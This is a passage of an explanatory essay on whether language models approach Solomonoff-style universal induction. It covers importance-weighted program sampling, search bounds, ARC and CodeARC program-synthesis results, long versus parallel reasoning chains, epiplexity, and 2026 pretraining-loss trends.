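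Showing the data to the model makes it propose more programs that fit, but also changes how often it proposes each one. Suppose the model writes "print 2n" with probability 0.02 and "print 2ⁿ" with probability 0.01 before it sees the data, and with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 afterwards. Then 100 samples drawn after it sees the data would contain about 50 copies of the first program and 10 of the second. Counting copies favors 6 over 8 as the next number by five to one, although both programs fit the data perfectly and the prior favors the first by only two to one.

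Importance sampling corrects this by dividing each program's prior probability by the probability that the model writes it. Each copy of "print 2n" gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each copy of "print 2ⁿ" gets 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. The weights total 2 and 1, so the system gives 6 a probability of 2/3 and 8 a probability of 1/3, matching the posterior. As the number of samples grows, the estimate converges to the full sum.

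Many systems use rougher weights or keep only one program. Keeping only one is risky for prediction. A deterministic program gives its next output probability 1 and everything else probability 0, so a single wrong prediction has infinite log loss. The same happens if all the programs kept make the same mistake. A simple safeguard is to mix the programs' prediction with the language model's own next-token prediction, with a weight of ½ each. The total loss is then at most one bit more than the better predictor's.

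### What a good proposal saves

Generating programs from random bits takes about 2^60, or 10^18, attempts on average to produce a particular 60-bit program. If a language model writes that program with probability 2^−12 per sample, the average falls to 4,096 samples. The chance of finding the program within 4,096 samples is about 63%, and a 95% chance takes about 12,300 samples.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the same trade-off as a bound on universal search. If a program A solves a problem in time T(A), and the system proposes A with probability m(A), the search takes at most

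C · T(A) / m(A),

where C is the cost of simulating A. With m(A) = 2^−L, this is the bound for Levin search. Each bit that training removes from the program's description, as measured by the model's probabilities, halves the search. The 48 bits saved in the example make it about 280 trillion times shorter.

The reduction in computation is smaller than the reduction in trials, because proposing a program takes many operations, which Achille and Soatto count as a single step. A model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 3 trillion operations to write 200 tokens, so 4,096 samples take about 10^16 operations. If each blind trial runs for 1,000 steps, 10^18 trials take 10^21 steps, so the model still reduces the work by a factor of about 100,000.

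The gain also depends on what the new problem has in common with the training data. Achille and Soatto show that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up is the amount of information that the training data and the solution share. That amount can't exceed the length of the shortest description of the process that generates the problems. If solutions were random draws from Solomonoff's prior, past solutions would almost never help with new ones.

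Because probabilities add up to 1, a model that makes some programs more likely must make others less likely. It may give an unfamiliar 60-bit program a probability of 2^−100, far below the 2^−60 that blind search gives it. If half the computation goes to blind search, the combined search takes at most twice as long as blind search alone.

Achille and Soatto assume that the system can check whether a solution is correct. A predictor can check only whether a program agrees with the data so far, and wrong programs can pass that test. The bound therefore limits the time needed to reach the right program, but the predictor may not be able to distinguish that program from wrong ones that also fit the data.

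### Compressing data by writing code

Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Kolmogorov Test*, asked language models to write the shortest program that prints a given sequence of bytes. The length of any correct program is an upper bound on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. The natural sequences were 128-byte pieces of Wikipedia text, human DNA and recorded speech. Random programs produced the synthetic sequences, using a small language with operations such as counting, repeating and interleaving.

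GPT-4o, the most accurate of the general models in the main comparison, wrote correct programs for 54% of the text sequences, 50% of the DNA and 45% of the synthetic sequences. But its correct programs were longer than gzip's output on every kind of data, and almost twice as long on text. Yoran and colleagues read a sample of correct programs from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B and found that over 95% of those for natural data essentially copied the input, compared with about 20% of those for synthetic data. A program that copies the input gives a valid upper bound, but it contains no pattern from which to predict the next byte.

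Training on a million pairs of programs and outputs worked much better, but only on data similar to the training set. A model with 8 billion weights reached 92.5% accuracy on new synthetic sequences, with programs 44% shorter than gzip's output. On natural data, its accuracy was at most 0.1%. The model had learned a good prior over programs in the small language used for training, but natural sequences seldom have short exact programs in that language.

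These results are for models from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The test is also a limited measure of prediction because it requires programs to reproduce every byte exactly, and speech and text contain many details that no short program determines. A program that gives likelier bytes higher probabilities can help a predictor, but it gets no credit on this test.

### Searching for grid transformations

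The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of visual puzzles by François Chollet. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), language models write these rules as Python programs. The table gives the share of 400 test puzzles that three of the models each solved.

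| Model | One program | 6,000 programs | 3,000 programs and 3,000 revisions | The same search after training on earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 32 billion weights | 1.5% | 12.9% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.5% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

GPT-4.1 solved 8% of the puzzles with one program per puzzle, and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 20.75%. Search therefore let a model with 7 billion weights outscore GPT-4.1 even without training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, reached 38.25% with one program.

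If the smallest model had a 1% chance of success per sample on every puzzle, 6,000 samples would solve practically all of them. It solved only 5.6%, so its chance of success must vary widely, with a few easy puzzles and many that it almost never solves. Revisions helped because the model received its failed program's output, which changed the distribution of its next attempts.

Training changed the distribution more. A program that fails its puzzle still correctly solves a different puzzle, the one whose answers are the grids it printed. Pourcel and colleagues relabeled failed programs this way and trained the model on them along with the successes. They could do this even for the test puzzles, without knowing the answers.

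To choose its answers, the system runs every program on the new grid and adds up the votes for each output grid. A program's vote is the share of the example pairs it gets right. The totals resemble a posterior because a grid gets more votes when more of the model's programs produce it, but the likelihood is softer. Suppose 40 programs get two of three examples right and produce grid A, while 20 programs get all three right and produce grid B. Grid A wins by about 27 votes to 20, although a strict posterior would give it no weight because its programs each fail an example. The system submits the two grids with the most votes, so it would also submit B.

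When Pourcel and colleagues pooled the programs from all five models they trained and chose answers by vote, they solved 52% of the puzzles. At least one program produced the right grid on 57.25%, so on about 5% of the puzzles a correct answer was available but the vote didn't select it. On almost 43%, no program produced the right grid.

### Keeping a posterior and choosing examples

The benchmark CodeARC hides a Python function and lets the solver ask for its output on chosen inputs. Chan and Cotterell (2026) use an explicit posterior over programs for this task in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*. Their prior is the language model's distribution over programs after it has seen the initial examples.

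The algorithm draws 64 programs and runs them on 64 test inputs. Programs with identical outputs on all of them form a group, so different ways of writing the same function pool their weight. The algorithm queries the hidden function on the input whose output should reduce uncertainty most, then gives zero weight to every program whose output differs. If too few programs remain, it draws new ones and gives them importance weights. It stops when one group has more than half the total weight, and returns a program from that group.

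A good prior also reduces the number of examples needed. If the right group starts with a weight of 2^−12, and no answer to any question has a predicted probability above 1/2, one group will hold a majority of the exact posterior after at most 12 questions. That group is the right one unless a group with more prior weight agrees with every answer. The practical algorithm would usually miss the right group, though, because 64 samples have only about a 1.6% chance of including a group with a weight of 2^−12.

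Chan and Cotterell compared their method with an agent that chose its own questions and kept no posterior, testing six models with 3 to 32 billion weights on 1,114 functions. With one initial example, their method raised accuracy from 25% to 33% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 6% to 24% for Olmo3-7B. With ten, it raised accuracy from 30% to 42% and from 11% to 33%, respectively. Ministral-8B was an exception, as its accuracy fell from 24% to 17% with one example.

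With one initial example, between 34% and 63% of runs returned a wrong program, depending on the model. In another 13% to 49%, no sampled program fitted all the answers. Almost no runs reached the limit of 30 examples. Runs that returned a program used fewer than three examples on average, because the models' priors were overconfident. The group of programs with the most initial weight was correct much less often than its weight implied.

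### Writing programs or predicting outputs directly

A model can also output the answer to an ARC puzzle without writing a program. In Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a small transformer trains from scratch on the example grids of all the puzzles, including those it will be tested on, and then generates the missing grids token by token. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original benchmark, and 7% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2.

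At the other extreme, some program searches use no neural network. *MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) looks for the program that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the grids, and solved 7% of the puzzles in the 2024 ARC Prize contest. Ferré reports that a language model trained further on each puzzle reached 55% that year by predicting grids directly. Case and Danger's 2026 system, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, keeps an approximate posterior over programs instead of a single best one. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combined with a neural solver, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone.

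Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from the winning score of 24.03% in 2025. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, terms that cover both program search and further training on each puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of games with no stated rules or goals, and scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with a human. In one of the strongest systems, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this method and 13.33% without it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored about 99% with it. Part of the gain may come from second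 attempts, since Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

OpenAI's models have also scored at or near 100% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets the model keep notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's own software it scored 99.9%, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100%. These scores don't show which method a model used, because it can work out a rule in its chain of thought and then output only the next move.

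On long sequences, writing a program has an advantage over direct prediction because an interpreter does the computation that the model would otherwise have to carry out for every symbol. For example, once a model has written a correct program for tracking five objects through a list of permutations, the interpreter can run it on a list of any length. The model still has to find the program, and its depth, context window and training limit which programs it is likely to write.

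### Which failures more samples repair

If the right program has probability q per sample, N samples all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. Drawing more samples works well when q is 2^−12, but when q is 2^−40 the system needs about a trillion samples. In the ARC experiments, the untrained model with 7 billion weights stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts. Revisions and training can help in such cases by raising q, but not if the program contains the random seed of a secure pseudorandom generator, because no efficient method can guess the seed from the output.

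Repeated samples make the search for a program that fits less efficient. If a model writes the same wrong program 90% of the time, only about six of 64 samples will contain a different one. More sampling eventually brings new programs, but it takes ten times as many samples. Repetition is harmless when estimating the posterior, because the number of copies reflects a program's probability.

Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026) found in *NARCISSUS* that when a language model must write programs in a language that is rare in its training data, asking it again mostly reproduces the same mistakes. Their system asks the model for a small set of programs at the start, then systematically searches the programs the language allows without calling the model again. The search favors pieces of code that the proposals used in similar places, but it gives every rule of the language's grammar a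 positive score, so wrong proposals can delay finding the right program but can't exclude it. The search solved 40% of ARC puzzles, compared with 13% for the proposals alone.

When a wrong program fits all the examples and has more prior weight than the right one, drawing more samples only gives a more accurate estimate of a misleading posterior. The remedy is more examples. In a comparison by Chan and Cotterell, Qwen2.5-32B found the right function 22% of the time when it drew 112 programs and used only the initial example, and 34% of the time when it drew about as many programs but could request further examples. More samples do help when a system chooses a wrong program because it never sampled the right one, and accuracy on CodeARC was still rising at 256 programs.

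In sequence prediction, each symbol is new data, so the system discards a wrong program as soon as the program's output differs from the sequence. The system then needs either the right program among the remaining programs or a new round of proposals.

Slow programs are a separate problem. Yoran and colleagues stopped any program still running after five seconds and counted it as a failure, even if it would eventually have printed the right sequence. Without a limit, the average running time can be infinite even when most programs finish almost at once. Suppose half of a model's programs run for 2 steps, a quarter for 4, an eighth for 8, and so on. Each group adds one step to the average, and there is no last group. Achille and Soatto therefore recommend dividing the time among many candidates, as Levin search does, instead of running each to completion. Sampling more programs helps if the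 model can write a faster one with the same output. If no faster program exists, the only remedy is more running time.

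## Whether more parameters and more computation approach universal induction

Larger models with more computation usually predict text better. To approach universal induction, they would also have to keep their total extra loss bounded on more and more kinds of sources. Adding parameters helps only with some sources, and so does adding computation.

### What each resource adds

More parameters let a model store more knowledge. A trillion four-bit weights can hold up to 500 gigabytes. If the weights store a random block longer than the context window, the model can predict repetitions of that block, but it still fails to predict repetitions of another random block of the same length. Wider layers do more arithmetic in parallel, but if the depth is fixed and the width grows at most polynomially with the input length, the model stays in TC0.

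How much extra depth helps depends on the task. Going from 60 layers to 120 could let a model multiply a list of permutations about 10^18 times longer, because it can multiply them in pairs. Repeated squaring has no known shortcut, so the same change would only about double the number of squarings the model could do.

A longer window adds memory, but it only delays failure on a sequence like 1 0 1 00 1 000 …. Once a run of zeros fills the window, the model can't tell when the next 1 is due. With a window of K symbols, this happens after about K²/2 symbols, or half a trillion for a window of a million. Doubling the window quadruples the delay.

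Reasoning tokens give a transformer more time and working space, and a user can increase their number without retraining the model. A transformer can solve every problem in P if the number of reasoning tokens can grow polynomially with the input length, but only problems in TC0 if that number has a fixed maximum.

The limit theorems describe what happens as parameters and computation keep growing. For any given program, some member of the family is large enough to run it. Shaw and colleagues' asymptotically optimal codes extend this result to compression. But no single member is large enough to run every program. The theorems also concern the best possible weights, which training may not find.

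### Why the approach to Solomonoff's mixture has no computable rate

The running total gets closer to M(x) as all programs run for longer, but no program can calculate how long they must run to reach a given accuracy. If one could, a computer could calculate M's predictions to any desired accuracy, and the diagonal argument would produce a computable sequence on which M's total loss grows without limit. That is impossible because M's total loss is bounded on every computable sequence.

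Short programs that run for a very long time cause the difficulty. Suppose a 60-bit program prints the data within a second and predicts a 0 next, while a 40-bit program needs 10^20 steps to print the same data and predicts a 1. Until the second program finishes, the approximation gives 0 a much higher probability than 1. Afterwards, it gives 1 about a million times the probability of 0. The longest finite wait for a program of up to L bits grows faster with L than any computable function, so a long period of stable predictions doesn't show that the approximation has converged.

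Time-bounded mixtures improve at a known rate, but an exhaustive search improves very slowly with more computation. A thousand times as much computation extends the search only from 30-bit programs to 40-bit ones. Trained models don't search exhaustively and can improve much faster on sources that resemble their training data, though these calculations don't predict how fast.

### One long chain or many short ones

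A system can spend extra computation on a longer chain of thought or on several independent chains whose answers it combines. Mirtaheri and colleagues compare the two on a graph problem. The graph has two separate, identical parts, and the model must decide which of two points is connected to a starting point.

The first proof shows that a chain of polynomial length can solve the problem, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does no better than guessing on large graphs. Each short chain is in TC0, and the vote adds only a majority gate, so the whole system stays in TC0. The proof assumes that TC0 doesn't contain L, which would follow if TC0 and NC1 differ.

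To study longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that a chain explores the graph by looking up the neighbors of one point at a time. If the graph consists of two paths of 20 links with shuffled labels, 19 lookups are always enough. With nine or fewer, the chance of a correct answer is exactly 1/2, so voting across any number of chains doesn't help.

Their second example shows an exponential gap even when the short chains are long enough to reach the target. Each part of the graph is a series of d junctions. Two routes lead from each junction to the next, one with l links and the other with 2l, and the shorter one can be identified only by following a route. With d = 400 and l = 5, the shortest path has about 2,000 links. Under the theorem, a chain with 2,400 lookups has a probability of success at most about six in a million higher than guessing, so a majority vote needs more than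 a billion such chains to be right two-thirds of the time. A single chain with 4,800 lookups can succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

This second theorem assumes that a chain can only look up points it has already discovered. That is a heuristic description of transformers, which can combine several links in one pass, so Mirtaheri and colleagues tested real models on such graphs. They trained a small transformer from scratch and selected its best attempt, and they took a majority vote over answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an older reasoning model. In both cases, within a range of chain lengths, a small cut in length required many more chains to compensate. When they trained transformers on graph problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, the chains gradually grew longer.

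The advantage of one long chain over many parallel chains depends on the task. Parallel chains can help estimate a prediction that sums over many possible chains, or find a solution that a checker can recognize. They can't replace a long calculation if every chain ends before reaching the necessary result.

The 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem used both kinds of computation. OpenAI's system proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, or about 100 years of agent time. Credit for the method is in dispute, but a computer has checked the proof. A single forward pass could not have written the proof because it produces only one next-token distribution.

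A simple program that checks every possible formal proof would also have found one, given unlimited time. The agents' achievement was to find one within days, which shows how effective a guided search can be but doesn't bound the system's loss on arbitrary sequences.

### What a limited observer can learn from data

More computation can also reveal patterns in data that previously looked random. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within the time limit, take the program P with the smallest value of

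length of P + expected log loss of P on the data.

The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, and its expected loss is the data's time-bounded entropy. Their sum is the length of a two-part code with a time limit, where epiplexity measures the part that describes the model and time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable.

The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and high time-bounded entropy, because the best efficient program for predicting it is essentially the very short one that assigns probability 1/2 to every bit.

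More computation doesn't always mean higher epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited time can simulate the rules exactly, while one with less time can learn which shapes persist, how they move and what happens when they collide. A description of this behavior can be much longer than the rules. As the time limit rises, epiplexity can therefore increase while the observer learns more about the shapes, then fall once there is enough time to simulate the rules directly.

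A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls evenly from 3 bits per token to 1 bit over a million tokens, the area is a million bits. On pseudorandom data, the curve stays flat and the area is close to zero. A more rigorous method has one model learn from another and adds up the KL divergence between their predictions during training.

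In the experiments, rearranging the same data could increase epiplexity and improve performance on unfamiliar tasks, even though it made the training loss worse. Finzi and colleagues also use epiplexity to explain why training on text transfers more broadly than training on images. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model acquires, not whether that structure is useful for a particular new task. A low final loss is therefore not the same as a large amount of learned structure, and neither establishes universality.

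### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes this stage as training a compressor and argues that developers should use its loss to compare progress.

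The published unit is log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct token, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A value of 1 equals about 1.44 bits per token. The table combines values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

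| Model | Log-perplexity | Bits per token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 1.43 | not given |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 1.31 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 1.30 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 1.30 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 1.30 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 1.26 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 1.10 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 1.06 | not given |

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that log-perplexity fell faster after February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The rate of decline was about 0.022 a year until that month and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the estimated speed-up ranges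 from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

The cause of the acceleration is uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI solved long-standing problems with larger training runs and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once, which would make part of the acceleration a temporary catch-up. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have affected the comparison. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and one that produces fewer, longer tokens can raise the loss per token even if the total loss stays the same.

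Anthropic's models also improved faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's data. 机器之心 reports that the loss on Anthropic's own test set was 0.313 for Claude 1, 0.279 for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. These values aren't comparable with OpenAI's because the companies use different data and units.

### What pretraining loss misses

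Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responds that this loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining and teaches models skills such as solving problems and writing code. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores rise from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper one.

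METR's researchers suggest a related reason why capability indices haven't accelerated to match the fall in loss. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. An index that allows long reasoning measures this ability, but pretraining loss doesn't. OpenAI likewise says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news.

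Pretraining loss therefore measures how well a base model predicts the next token directly, while the capability index also reflects how well the finished model uses longer computations. A model could improve on either measure without coming closer to universal prediction.

### Testing the inference from lower loss to universal induction

A lower loss on human text doesn't show how a model would predict the output of an unfamiliar program, so falling loss doesn't by itself show progress toward Solomonoff induction. Weights & Biases connects the two in an account of GPT-4.5, since both involve compression. It describes Solomonoff induction as finding the shortest program that reproduces the data, but Solomonoff's method actually averages over all programs that fit.

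Loss on text can fall just because a model knows more about people and code. Suppose a test set of a million tokens contains 10,000 uses of names from one software library. If a newer model has learned those names and saves 5 bits on each use, its average loss falls by 0.05 bits per token. That is about 0.035 nats, the unit OpenAI uses, which is more than the average yearly improvement before 2026. The newer model may still be no better at tracking permutations or learning a new rule from examples.

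The loss could also have fallen because the models learn better from the context, which would be more relevant to universal prediction. Results on OpenAI's test set can't separate the two explanations. Even large improvements don't imply that the models compute anything shallow circuits can't. If the base models are ordinary transformers of fixed depth, the whole decline from 0.99 to 0.732 came from models that compute only functions in TC0.

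No improvement in predicting text would extend to every computable source. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient model can predict their output. A realistic test of universality should therefore use sources that some fast program can predict.

In one such test, researchers could draw new programs at random after training ends, run them to produce long sequences, and represent the symbols with arbitrary tokens so that knowledge of ordinary text helps little. They could then give the same sequences to models of several sizes and measure each model's total extra loss compared with the true source.

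If larger models are approaching universal prediction, their total extra loss should level off on a growing share of the programs. It should also level off at a lower value for simple programs than for complex ones. If larger models mainly store more information about people and code, their loss on text should fall while their results on the new programs change little.

The sequences would have to be long. A model that loses an extra 0.01 bits per symbol has lost only 10 bits after 1,000 symbols, which could be the normal loss from identifying a 30-bit program. After 100,000 symbols it has lost 1,000 bits, which is much harder to explain that way. The earlier experiment with GPT-2 used mostly short sequences, so it couldn't reliably distinguish these cases.

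Researchers would also need to report results for individual programs, because a good average can hide a complete failure on rare ones. Lists of permutations and repeating blocks could show whether depth or memory caused a failure. Pseudorandom sequences would serve as a control, since good predictions on them would mean the generator was weak or the seed had leaked. Researchers should test each model with and without reasoning tokens. When a model reasons, they should average its probabilities over several chains, since a single sampled chain can misrepresent the model's prediction.

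A finite test can't prove a guarantee about every program or every length. But if a model's total extra loss kept rising steadily on a short, fast program, that would be strong evidence against universality, whatever the model's loss on human text.
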